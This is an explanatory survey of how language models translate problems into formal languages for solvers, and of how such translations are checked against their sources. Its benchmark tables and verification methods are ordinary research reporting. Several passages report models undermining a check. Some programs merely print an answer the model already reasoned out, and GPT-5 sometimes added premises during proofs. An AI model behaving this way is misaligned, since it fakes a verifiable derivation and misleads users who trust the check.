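He and Wang compared the two ways of working on five datasets. GPT-4o answered each question by reasoning step by step in text. It then wrote programs for the same questions in Prolog or in Python with a solver library, with up to ten attempts to get a program that ran. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt:

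| Dataset | Content | Text only | Prolog | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems | 94.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| GSM-Reversed | the answer given, one input hidden | 90.3% | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| GSM-Hard | word problems with large numbers | 69.1% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic grids, from 2×2 to 6×6 | 28.2% | 28.9% | 38.1% |
| EntailmentBank | conclusions drawn from several stated facts | 81.8% | 27.4% | not tested |

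He and Wang then added a worked example in which each sentence of the problem appeared as a comment, followed by its formal version. On ZebraLogic, accuracy rose to 58.8% with Prolog and 71.7% with Python, compared with 28.2% for text alone. On GSM-Hard, Prolog reached 78.0%. On GSM-Reversed, the best solver result was 87.8%, still slightly below text alone.

A solver suits the logic grids, which state every rule and need a long search, and GSM-Hard, whose large numbers need exact arithmetic. Ordinary word problems need only a few easy steps, so a solver adds little, and the translation adds a chance of error.

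EntailmentBank relies heavily on readers' background knowledge. For example, it includes the statement that when plants absorb carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the amount there falls. A person reads this as cause and effect, but a program can use it only if the amounts, the change and the connection between them are spelled out.

The fall from 81.8% to 27.4% probably overstates the harm, because He and Wang tested EntailmentBank only with Prolog and without a worked example. In that setup, the solver barely helped on ZebraLogic either. A drop is still consistent with LINC's trouble with unstated knowledge, such as the missing premise that Harry is a person.

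A solver also made up for a weaker model. CodeLlama-13B, a small programming model, solved 20.0% of the harder logic grids with Python, while GPT-4o solved 8.9% in text.

Even GPT-4o's Python programs solved only 12.5% of the 6×6 grids, down from 75% at 4×4. Its Prolog programs failed more abruptly, solving at least 65% of the puzzles at every size with up to 8 million possible arrangements and none at any size with more than 190 million. Translation errors would probably have lowered accuracy more gradually, so the pattern suggests that the Prolog programs built whole arrangements before checking the clues and ran out of time. A solver can prune the search only if the program lets it apply the clues to partial arrangements.

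The type of solver also matters. Answer-set programming is a form of logic programming designed for rules with exceptions. A conclusion holds by default, and the program withdraws it if an exception applies. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares this approach with SMT solving. The SMT pipeline did better on logic grids, scoring 84.0% on the largest ZebraLogic puzzles. On two versions of MultiLogicNMR, which tests reasoning with default rules, it scored 35.8% and 35.0%, barely above chance, while answer-set programming scored 92.9% and 84.3%. In the logic that SMT solvers use, new information never cancels an earlier conclusion, so the translated rule must include each exception explicitly, as Dana's leave rule does.

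### The case that better models will make solvers redundant

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that make use of more computation eventually overtake systems built on human knowledge. On this view, formal languages and solvers are temporary supports for models that cannot yet reason well enough.

Results on the ZebraLogic puzzles offer some support. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025 that reasons at length before answering, solved 91.7% of them without a solver. GPT-4o reached 71.7% only with a solver and a worked example.

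Direct answers also did better in a broader comparison. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 problems from each of four sets: calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and ZebraLogic. The models either answered directly or wrote a program, in Python or for Z3, which they could revise up to five times. Direct answers were more accurate in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set.

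The programs also did badly on complex problems, although the computer should have handled the hard part. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the Python programs were less than half as accurate on the most constrained fifth of the problems as on the least constrained fifth. Most of the semantic errors were misstated constraints, such as 9:16 where the problem required 9:18, which a solver cannot detect.

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a symbolic component that became redundant when paired with a larger model. This deterministic stage proposed statements that might help to verify a program, and its proposals alone settled 75 of 323 hard problems. With the stage added, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved a net 36 more problems. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B had no net gain, because it found the same provable statements without help.

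Recent reasoning models often solve the problem themselves even when the prompt tells them to leave it to the solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 outputs from three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. In 85% of them, the model assigned or ruled out values in its reasoning before it wrote the program. This took up 24% of all reasoning tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and price output. The program then usually worked out the same answer again.

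### What a solver still offers

Sutton's essay names search and learning as general methods that benefit from more computation. A solver is a search program, so his argument is stronger against hand-written knowledge than against solvers. A model can also learn to use a solver. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, train a model by trial and reward to call Z3 over several turns, and report large gains both on logic tasks similar to those in training and on different ones. TU Wien's *Neurosymbolic AI and Solver-LLM Integration* (2025) describes MCP Solver, software that lets Claude, GPT-4 and other models call four kinds of solver while they reason.

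Skaisgiris and colleagues had a model write each puzzle clue as a call to a documented function, and a program then searched for the solution. If the program found no solution or more than one, the model revised its calls. Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic this way, compared with 91.7% for o3-mini.

The difference grew on 400 larger puzzles, with seven or eight houses and up to ten properties. GPT-OSS-20B solved 84.75% of them with the solver. Without it, the model reached its 30,720-token limit on every puzzle before answering. A higher limit might have helped, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models. However, *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) found the same weakness in leading models. Larger models were better at combining several statements but still had severe difficulty with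 large numbers of combinations.

Token limits can distort these comparisons in either direction. On ZebraLogic, Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed 4,096 output tokens per call, and GPT-OSS-20B with the solver got only 33.5% of the largest puzzles right. With the higher allowance, it solved 94.2% of the easier group in the new set, where every puzzle was larger than any in ZebraLogic.

**Time per query.** A model that answers directly has to reason again for every question, whereas a program can apply a finished translation to new facts without calling the model. In one test by Ramírez and Alvarez, a small model took 11.3 seconds to translate an ordering puzzle and 3.6 seconds to answer it directly, and the solver took about 3 milliseconds. If a text and its questions took the same amounts of time, translating the text once would be faster than answering directly from the fourth question on.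 Translation saves no time if every question comes with a new text or needs its own translation.

**A derivation that can be rerun.** Rerunning a program protects the user only if the program itself computes the answer. In the later study by Amonkar and colleagues, 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took some or all of the answer from the model's own reasoning, and 47 of those simply printed it. When the model's reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently found the right answer.

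Checking outputs does not reveal when a program merely prints a correct answer. For two scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places in the prompt with placeholders, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the redundant solving without lowering accuracy. The model also could not write the answer into the program, because it never saw the real values. With placeholders, one of the two models they tested wrote 54% more reasoning, much of it about unusual values the program might receive. Warnings in the prompt were easier to apply but removed only about a quarter of the redundant solving.

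### When the supplied rules conflict with what the model learned

Contracts and policies often give ordinary words special meanings, so a system has to follow the rules it is given, even unusual ones. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using a small programming language. Eleven models received a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and predicted the final value of each variable. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" subtracted and "<" meant "greater than".

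On short programs written by people, the swap lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 98% to 7%. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 100% to 63% and GPT-5-mini from 100% to 79%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 99% to 98%. Unfamiliar symbols caused much smaller losses, and in a separate test most models matched the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly. The models therefore had trouble mainly with the symbols' old meanings, not with the notation.

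Even Gemini often failed on longer programs. Its accuracy on computer-generated programs with deeply nested loops and conditions was 69% under the normal rules and 39% under the swapped ones. When the models had to list every step and the rule behind it, the best result on the short programs was 35%.

An interpreter applies the rules it is given, even when they are unusual. Thimmaiah and colleagues used two interpreters to produce the correct answers under both normal and swapped rules. This is good evidence for leaving execution to a program, at least with models from 2025, the newest in the study. It doesn't show that a language model would translate an unusual rule faithfully. If a handbook defines a "month" as four weeks of completed shifts, a model might still write a calendar month into the formula.

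### Time limits and questions no solver can always settle

Constraint problems such as logic grids are NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and the search can grow exponentially in the worst case. Solvers work well in practice because most real problems have enough structure to let them prune the search.

Full first-order logic is harder. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a complete prover will find a proof, given enough time and memory. If it doesn't follow, the search may never end. The problem is undecidable, which means that no program can tell in every case whether a conclusion follows. Arithmetic can be undecidable too. Solvers can always settle formulas that only add and compare whole numbers, but no method works for every formula that also multiplies unknowns together. The leave rule compares months with a fixed number, so it is well within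 what solvers can always settle.

Builders therefore set a time limit. A timeout proves nothing, so it differs from the "unknown" in the table above, which means the solver has proved that the premises leave the question open. A system that stores both as "unknown" could send someone to look for a missing fact when the file is complete.

Restricting the language avoids the problem but limits what can be expressed. Ramírez and Alvarez allow only a fixed list of objects and no functions that could create new ones. They have at most seven objects to put in order, so there are no more than 7! = 5,040 possible orders, and their solver can test them all.

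### What small models gain, by type of problem

On a laptop, the usual way to get a more reliable answer is to ask the model several times and take a majority vote. Ramírez and Alvarez compared five votes with a single translation that a program checked, repaired and solved. They used three small models and 120 problems per test, or 60 for the simpler public puzzles:

| Type of problem | Model | One direct answer | Five answers and a vote | Translation and solver |
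|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated orderings | Qwen | 67.5% | 70.0% | 98.3% |
| Generated orderings | Gemma | 37.5% | 36.7% | 68.3% |
| Rules about groups | Qwen | 85.0% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Rules about groups | Gemma | 40.8% | 43.3% | 60.8% |
| Rules about groups | Phi | 18.3% | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| Public puzzles, pairs only | Qwen | 85.0% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Public puzzles, pairs and positions | Qwen | 31.7% | 28.3% | 93.3% |
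| Public puzzles, pairs and positions | Gemma | 35.0% | 35.0% | 37.5% |

A rule about groups might require every data task to come before every modelling task. Qwen already answered most questions with such rules correctly in one short call, so the solver added only delay. Phi seldom produced a usable translation. The solver helped most clearly on the public puzzles with positions such as "second from the left". With seven objects to order, Qwen answered 2.5% correctly alone and 92.5% with the solver.

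However, the model could write only 128 tokens for each direct answer but at least 1,024 for a translation. 128 tokens leave little room to work through seven objects, so the limit may explain part of the gap.

The pipeline used one model call where the vote used five, and it used 31% to 50% fewer tokens in every test but one. The exception was the public puzzles with positions, where Qwen's translations were so long that they used 14% more tokens than five short answers, though the pipeline still finished sooner. On the rules about groups, the pipeline was slower than the vote with both Qwen and Gemma. Stopping the vote once the answers agreed reduced the number of calls by less than one per question on average and was about as accurate as the full vote. Ramírez and Alvarez did not measure energy.

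### Sending each question to the cheapest tool that can answer it

Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, measured energy use on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. Their router sorts questions before any language model runs. It replaces each word with a broad type, such as number, operator or name, and matches the resulting sequence against learned patterns. Arithmetic, algebra and logic questions go to deterministic tools, and only word problems go to Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

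The test had 100 questions, 25 of each kind. In the best of the alternative systems, called Program-of-Thought, the same model writes a Python program for every question. In another, the model has the same tools as the router but chooses among them itself:

| System | Correct answers | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens per word problem | 98.3% | 141.3 mWh |
| Router, up to 30 tokens per word problem | 78.0% | 33.1 mWh |
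| Program-of-Thought | 72.0% | 94.7 mWh |
| Model chooses the tool | 58.7% | 75.0 mWh |

The router's highest accuracy and its lowest energy use come from different settings. Sadhu and colleagues report that it runs 8.8 times faster than Program-of-Thought and uses 2.8 times less energy. Those figures are for a 30-token limit, at which it solves only 12% of the word problems. With 512 tokens it solves 93.3% of them but uses about 1.5 times as much energy as Program-of-Thought. In an earlier version, also with 512 tokens, a word problem took more than two minutes, while the deterministic tools answered in 1 to 11 milliseconds.

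Logic questions account for 21 percentage points of the router's 26-point lead over Program-of-Thought. The router's logic tool answered all of them, while the model's Python programs answered only 16%. When the model chose the tool itself, it often failed to call the logic tool, and it garbled some of its calls to the algebra tool.

The logic questions were also unusually easy to translate because they follow set patterns, such as "All cats are animals", which an ordinary program can turn into rules without a language model. Similarly, the router sorted questions perfectly because the four kinds look very different from one another, and a simple set of hand-written rules did just as well. A clinic or farm using such a device would receive questions in less regular wording, and more of them would have to go to the slow and costly model.

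## Checking that the formal version matches its source

Suppose Carl has eight months of service and no warnings. If a language model misreads his file and writes `Months(carl) = 18`, the solver validly derives that Carl may take study leave. If the model writes `MayTake(carl)` as a fact, the solver returns the same answer without applying the rule. The staff file supports neither statement, but the solver can't detect this because it has no access to the file.

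A model that reasons in text can reach a wrong answer through bad reasoning. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing the reasoning to a solver moves the problem to the premises, where an error can be just as convincing because the derivation from it is valid. Finding such errors requires comparing the formal version with something else, such as a second translation, a restatement in words, a set of test cases or the source passage.

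### Comparing several translations

A system can have the model translate the same text several times and check that the versions agree. Comparing them as text would reject harmless differences, such as `Months(x) >= 12` in one version and `not (Months(x) < 12)` in another. An SMT solver can look for a situation in which one version is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the versions are logically equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. If one version requires "at least twelve months" and the other "more than twelve months", the counterexample is an employee with exactly twelve months, a case someone can look up in the handbook. Amazon's policy checker, covered in the next section, uses redundant translation in this way.

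The versions need a common vocabulary, because a solver treats `FinalWarning` and `FinalWrittenWarning` as unrelated. Comparing versions also catches only the errors that appear in some translations but not others. If a handbook defines a month as four weeks of completed shifts and the model always writes calendar months, the versions will agree on the wrong definition.

### Why extra votes stop helping

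Li and colleagues work out how far voting can reduce errors. Suppose that on a share β of queries, the translations tend to make the same mistake. On those queries, each translation leads to the same wrong answer with a probability of at least 1 − σ, where σ is below one half. On all other queries, each leads to the right answer with a probability of at least 1/2 + δ₀. Apart from the shared mistake, the translations are independent. The system makes k translations, gives an answer if more than half of them lead to it, and otherwise abstains. The probability of a wrong answer then has a lower and an upper limit:

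**β × (1 − e^(−2k(1/2 − σ)²)) ≤ P(wrong answer) ≤ β + e^(−2kδ₀²)**

Both exponential terms shrink towards zero as k grows, so both limits approach β. Extra votes cancel out independent errors, but they also make the shared wrong answer more likely to win.

With β = 3%, δ₀ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and 25 votes, the exponent in the lower limit is −2 × 25 × 0.4² = −8, and e^(−8) is about 0.0003, which gives 3.0%. In the upper limit, the exponent is −2 × 25 × 0.3² = −4.5, and e^(−4.5) is about 0.011, which gives 4.1%. With 100 votes, both limits are 3.0%.

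With two votes, the limits are 1.4% and 72.8%. The upper limit is high partly because it counts abstentions as errors. A direct calculation gives a lower one. Outside the shared mistakes, both translations are wrong at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so overall both are wrong at most 3% + 97% × 4%, or about 6.9%, of the time.

But nobody knows β, σ and δ₀ in practice, and two votes aren't enough to determine them. Suppose a system translates each of 300 yes-or-no questions twice. Both translations lead to the right answer 252 times, they disagree 36 times, and both lead to the wrong answer 12 times. At least two patterns of error would produce these counts on average. In the first, the model always mistranslates 10 questions, has a 10% chance of error on another 200 and gets the other 90 right. In the second, it has a 40% chance of error on 75 questions and gets the other 225 right. Enough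 votes would remove nearly all the errors in the second pattern, but no number of votes would correct the 10 questions that the model always mistranslates in the first.

### Translating the formula back into words

A model can also restate the formula in ordinary words, called back-translation, and a person or a second model can compare the restatement with the source. The first model should not see the source, or it may paraphrase the source instead of the formula.

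In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal version, written for the program verifier Dafny or the proof checkers Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In one pair, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list. One model, given only the formal version, described the result as the list without its last element. A second model compared that description with the requirement and reported the mismatch.

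Each method's score is the average of two rates, the share of faithful versions it approved and the share of unfaithful versions it rejected. Across the four languages, back-translation scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. A single call that showed a model both the requirement and its formal version scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or between 83.0% and 88.9% when the prompt also listed harmless rewrites and typical mismatches. The share of unfaithful versions that back-translation rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points when the restating model saw the requirement.

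Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, back-translation caught 88.4% of the unfaithful versions, while the single call with the list caught 95.9%. Stronger judges gained less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored at least 91.4% in a single call, and a variant of back-translation was within a point of the single call with the list.

The unfaithful versions in this test were deliberate alterations, many of them simple negations, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. Amster and colleagues cite *Mathesis*, a 2025 study of Lean statements written by models, in which back-translation did worse than direct comparison, with an F1 score of 0.65 against 0.85. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. *SemantEq* (2026) also cites a large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review on a set of mathematics problems.

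A solver can make the final comparison if the model translates the restatement back into logic. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with a fixed vocabulary for each area. Before any repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area. When a model identified the faulty step and then repaired it, the range rose to 78.9% to 94.7%.

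Equivalent formulas were weak evidence that the original formula matched its rule. A separate language model, which itself makes mistakes on legal text, compared each rule with its restatement and judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 16.2% of the rules with equivalent formulas and 28.7% of the others. If the first translation drops a condition, the restatement and the second translation lack it too, so the formulas still match. A mismatch doesn't prove that the original formula was wrong either, because the restatement sometimes turned an exception into a positive rule, and the second translation then reversed its meaning.

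*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the source and its restatement clause by clause, checking that every clause in either text appears in the other. This makes a dropped condition easier to find than it would be with a single overall verdict.

### Testing the formula on chosen cases

A test case reveals a mistake only if the mistake changes the result for that case. If the source requires at least twelve months of service but the formula requires more than twelve, only a test with an employee at exactly twelve months would expose the error. A solver can check whole classes of cases, for example whether every employee under a final warning is ineligible for leave under the formula.

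*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) applies this idea to theorems in Lean. Each intended theorem comes with several smaller statements that follow from it and together imply it. For the leave rule, these could be that employees with at least twelve months of service and no final warning may take leave, and that employees under a final warning may not. A translation passes only if it implies each smaller statement and the smaller statements together imply it. The first test catches missing content, and the second catches invented content.

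If both tests succeed, the translation is equivalent to the intended theorem. But the tests require a correct formal version of that theorem. Mathematicians checked one for each of the 178 problems, and preparing the tests then took about ten minutes per problem. That effort is reasonable for a benchmark, where many systems translate the same text. A company formalising its handbook for the first time has no such reference, so its staff must write down the answers they expect. A later section covers this kind of human review.

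### CPUNeSy's gates for premises and conclusions

CPUNeSy, the system that Li and colleagues built, treats every fact or rule from the language model as a proposal. Its rules are Horn rules, in which one or more conditions lead to a single conclusion. A proposal has to pass the premise gate before the solver can use it:

1. The gate rejects the proposal if its form or types are wrong, or if the source checker finds that the source doesn't support it.
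2. It stores an accepted proposal with the supporting evidence and the checker's log.
3. It drops any premise that already follows from the others, then rechecks earlier conclusions against the new set.

A conclusion has to pass a different gate. The system must supply a complete derivation that starts from accepted premises and contains no circular steps. A verifier checks each step, and the gate rejects a derivation that exceeds a set depth. If the gate accepts the conclusion, it stores the derivation's steps and depth, the premises the steps depend on, and the verifier's log. Li and colleagues call this record a certificate.

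One test question concerns Chen and Zhou, who sign a subscription form in which they agree to conclude a service contract within thirty days. Chen then refuses without cause, and the question is whether Zhou may claim damages. Two translations produced the same four facts: the form exists, the parties agreed to conclude a contract later, the parties and subject are clear, and Chen refused. The conclusion follows in three steps:

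| Step | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The form is a preliminary contract | first three facts; judicial interpretation, article 6 |
| 2 | Chen breached the duty to conclude the main contract | step 1 and the refusal; judicial interpretation, article 7 |
| 3 | Zhou may claim damages | steps 1 and 2; Chinese Civil Code, article 495 |

Li and colleagues reconstructed this record from the stored facts and the fixed rules, because not every test setup archived complete records.

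**Forbidding conclusions as facts.** The system can prevent the model from stating as fact any predicate that a rule concludes. For the leave rule, the model could write `Months` and `FinalWarning` but not `MayTake`. The answer about Carl's leave could then come only from applying the rule. The model could still get a fact wrong, for example by writing eighteen months instead of eight.

On 240 contract-law questions, two translations agreed on a wrong answer nine times when the model could use any predicate, and never when the prompt limited which predicates it could use. In some of the errors made without the limit, the model had stated as a fact the conclusion it was supposed to derive. This limit was only an instruction in the prompt, but in a separate test a program enforced it and blocked all 120 conclusions that the researchers had inserted as facts.

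The system also has to prevent changes to the premises after translation. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes added premises during the proof. Comparing the premises before and after the proof reveals these additions, but not premises that the model mistranslated.

Li and colleagues prove a soundness theorem with three guarantees that hold as the system adds and removes premises. Every stored premise has a record of its support that someone can recheck. Every conclusion the system returns or stores follows from the current premises within the depth limit. If someone withdraws a source, the system removes every stored conclusion that depends on it.

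The theorem assumes that both the step verifier and the source checker are sound. A program can verify steps soundly when the rules are simple. A sound source checker would accept only premises that the source supports, and Li and colleagues do not establish that the checkers in their tests on ordinary text do this. The theorem therefore guarantees that the derivation is valid, but how far the premises can be trusted still has to be measured.

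### What the solver adds and what the gates add

Li and colleagues compared text answers with a solver that used one translation and with the restricted system, which answered only if two translations agreed. The table gives the share of all questions answered correctly, with abstentions counted as errors:

| Questions | Model | Text only | Text with sources | Solver, one translation | Solver, two votes |
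|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 on contract law | K3 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| 200 on an Isabelle proof library | K3 | 53.5% | 55.0% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| 200 on a Lean proof library | Seed 2.0 Lite | 50.0% | 51.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| 200 on a Lean proof library | DeepSeek | 51.5% | 50.0% | 83.5% | 79.0% |

The solver accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. On the half of the contract questions where one link in the chain of reasoning was missing, text answers were right 69.2% of the time, against 99.2% for the solver with one translation. The solver has an advantage on the proof-library questions because they ask what follows through dependencies that the library already records.

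On the contract questions, a single translation gave 237 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 1 abstention. Two votes gave 233 right answers, none wrong and 7 abstentions, and used twice as many tokens. The two-vote system correctly answered all three questions that the single translation had missed, but the seven it abstained on were ones the single translation had got right. The difference in overall accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. Two other models, DeepSeek-chat and Qwen2.5-72B, more often made the same mistake twice. With two votes, 16.4% of the answers DeepSeek-chat gave and 12.0% of those Qwen2.5-72B gave were still wrong, and both models did worse overall than in their best text-only results.

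To measure rechecking against the source separately, Li and colleagues used ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the same pairs of translations and had a model compare each contributing fact with the contract. If the model did not confirm a fact, the system abstained. In MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the model extracts values from a clinical note and a trusted program does the calculation.

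| Test and model | Condition for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI, DeepSeek | two votes agree | 1,533 | 252 | 306 | 85.4% | 14.1% |
| ContractNLI, DeepSeek | also passes source recheck | 1,482 | 189 | 420 | 79.9% | 11.3% |
| ContractNLI, Seed | two votes agree | 858 | 128 | 51 | 95.1% | 13.0% |
| ContractNLI, Seed | also passes source recheck | 844 | 120 | 73 | 93.0% | 12.4% |
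| MedCalc, DeepSeek | one valid extraction | 824 | 88 | 188 | 82.9% | 9.6% |
| MedCalc, DeepSeek | two extractions agree | 698 | 35 | 367 | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| MedCalc, Seed | one valid extraction | 866 | 103 | 131 | 88.1% | 10.6% |
| MedCalc, Seed | two extractions agree | 797 | 61 | 242 | 78.0% | 7.1% |

Rechecking removed a quarter of DeepSeek's remaining wrong answers on ContractNLI but only 6% of Seed's. It also removed 51 of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14 of Seed's. Rechecking misses some errors because the rechecking model can misread a clause the same way the translating model did.

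On ContractNLI, only answers of "entails" or "contradicts" can receive a certificate. Of the certified answers, 12.0% were wrong for DeepSeek and 12.8% for Seed. On MedCalc, the calculators gave the right result for every question when given the right values, so all remaining errors came from extraction.

### When an abstention is worth its cost

A stricter check is worthwhile if the wrong answers it prevents cost more than the abstentions it adds. Apart from computing costs, this means:

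**cost of a wrong answer ÷ cost of an abstention > extra abstentions ÷ wrong answers prevented**

For DeepSeek on ContractNLI, rechecking added 114 abstentions and prevented 63 wrong answers, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an abstention. For Seed, it added 22 abstentions and prevented 8 wrong answers, which raises the threshold to 2.75. The threshold for requiring a second extraction on MedCalc is about 3.4 for DeepSeek and 2.6 for Seed. The check is easy to justify if an abstention takes ten minutes of a nurse's time and a wrong result could lead to a wrong dose. But a shopping assistant might not be worth running if it refers a third of its customers to staff.

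Accuracy on answered questions can make a cautious system look better than it is, because it probably abstains on the harder questions. On ContractNLI, DeepSeek was right in 88.7% of the cases it answered, but in only 70.9% of all cases. Its plain text answers were right 79.9% of the time.

Some systems send the questions they abstain on to a less reliable method. On MedCalc, Li and colleagues had the same model answer these questions in text, with the formulas supplied. This raised accuracy over all questions to 90.1% for Seed and 90.4% for DeepSeek. But about one in five fallback answers was wrong, so users need to know which answers came from the fallback.

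### Telling a translation error from a reasoning error

Solvers can also check reasoning that a model writes in ordinary text, but a failed check is ambiguous. Suppose a model writes "Dana has fourteen months of service, so she may take leave", and the solver finds a counterexample in which Dana is under a final warning. Either the model's reasoning skipped a premise, or the translation into formal terms dropped one that was in the text.

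*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases by translating each step into Prolog twice, once directly from the text and once from a stricter restatement that brings out hidden assumptions. A Self-Auditor then compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two versions. If they differ widely, or if the failure disappears after a small rewrite that still fits the text, it attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise the solver checks whether the premises contradict each other and whether the step follows from them. The system then reports the faulty step with evidence, such as a counterexample or a missing premise, and a model uses the report to repair the reasoning.

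On 240 human-audited examples, SymDiag separated sound from defective reasoning with an F1 of 70.7 out of 100, the highest of the methods compared. The score fell substantially without the Self-Auditor. This F1 score measures whether SymDiag detects defective reasoning, not whether it attributes the defect to the right stage.

After several rounds of feedback from the Self-Auditor, the share of cases that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. Most of that gain came from repairing programs that would not run. Syntax errors, which Cui and colleagues count as translation errors, fell from 20.1% to almost zero, and execution failures fell from 5.5% to below 1%. The remaining failures, which concern the logic, fell only from about 21% to about 18%. SymDiag also accepts the reasoning if all its steps pass in either approved version, so an overly permissive translation can hide a real defect.

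### How well automatic checks agree with experts

Most of the 2026 studies that compare automatic checks with expert judgement concern mathematics. Han and colleagues had two experts assess translations that compiled in Lean, produced by six setups of AI agents:

| Check | Agreement with the experts | Correct translations approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles in Lean | 17.8% | 100% |
| Majority of nine votes from three language models | 78.5% | 9.3% |
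| Automatic proof of equivalence to one reference | 80.6% | 18.6% |
| Tests built from smaller statements | 98.8% | 93.0% |

Only 17.8% of these translations were correct, so a check that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts 82.2% of the time. The language-model judges agreed with the experts less often than that. On shorter undergraduate problems, they agreed 80.0% of the time, the same as a check that approved every translation that compiled.

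*Beyond Compilation* reports a better result for judges on university textbook statements. Its rule accepts a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score it at least nine out of ten. On 59 translations by a separate system, the rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The majority confirmed 44 of the 46 approvals but only 10 of the 13 rejections. The reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of the cases, depending on the pair. Gemini added little independent evidence, since it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

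As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less likely to be correct. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of its rejections are correct. *Beyond Compilation* found a similar pattern when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A review by other language models classed only 4 of GPT-5.2's 54 rejections as translation errors. That review misses about one error in six, and Claude Opus 5.5 took part in it, but Lean independently proved nine pairs of translations equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently. A system that abstains whenever an older judge rejects a translation could therefore lose many correct answers while preventing few wrong ones.

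Judges also need the context of the text they are checking. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) linked phrases in the source to the matching parts of the formal version and labelled each link for faithfulness. They also prepared 146 items without the surrounding context and assumptions. Astra recognised only 28.2% of those that could not be decided without that information.

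## Checking answers and actions against a written policy

A company that answers thousands of questions from one handbook can translate the rules into a formal representation once, have people correct the translation, and reuse it. Human review of the rules is affordable because its cost is spread over many answers. But checking each answer still depends on an automatic translation of the question and answer that nobody has reviewed.

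Since August 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has offered a checker of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). ARc tests a chatbot's answer against a policy model, which is a written policy turned into typed variables and logical rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explains how ARc works and reports its test results.

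### One question about a park ticket

An and colleagues use an invented park with these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can buy credits for $0.60 each, in multiples of five. A credit pays $1 of the fee, and credits can cover up to half of it. Anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off.
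- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it is not.

**From policy to policy model.** ARc splits the policy into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers. If a declaration is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. ARc then combines the passages. It treats variables with very similar descriptions as one variable, and it renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning. This reduces the risk of one concept ending up under two names, although a wrong merger would turn two concepts into one. Two of the resulting rules are:

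```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)
```

In SMT-LIB, the operator comes before its operands. The first line sets the low-season fee at 0.75 times the base fee, and the second limits credits to half of the discounted fee.

ARc uses a subset of SMT-LIB without quantifiers such as "every" or "some", so its rules describe one case at a time. For example, a handbook rule that at most two members of a team may be on leave at once would need a variable for the number already away, and its value would have to come from outside the rules.

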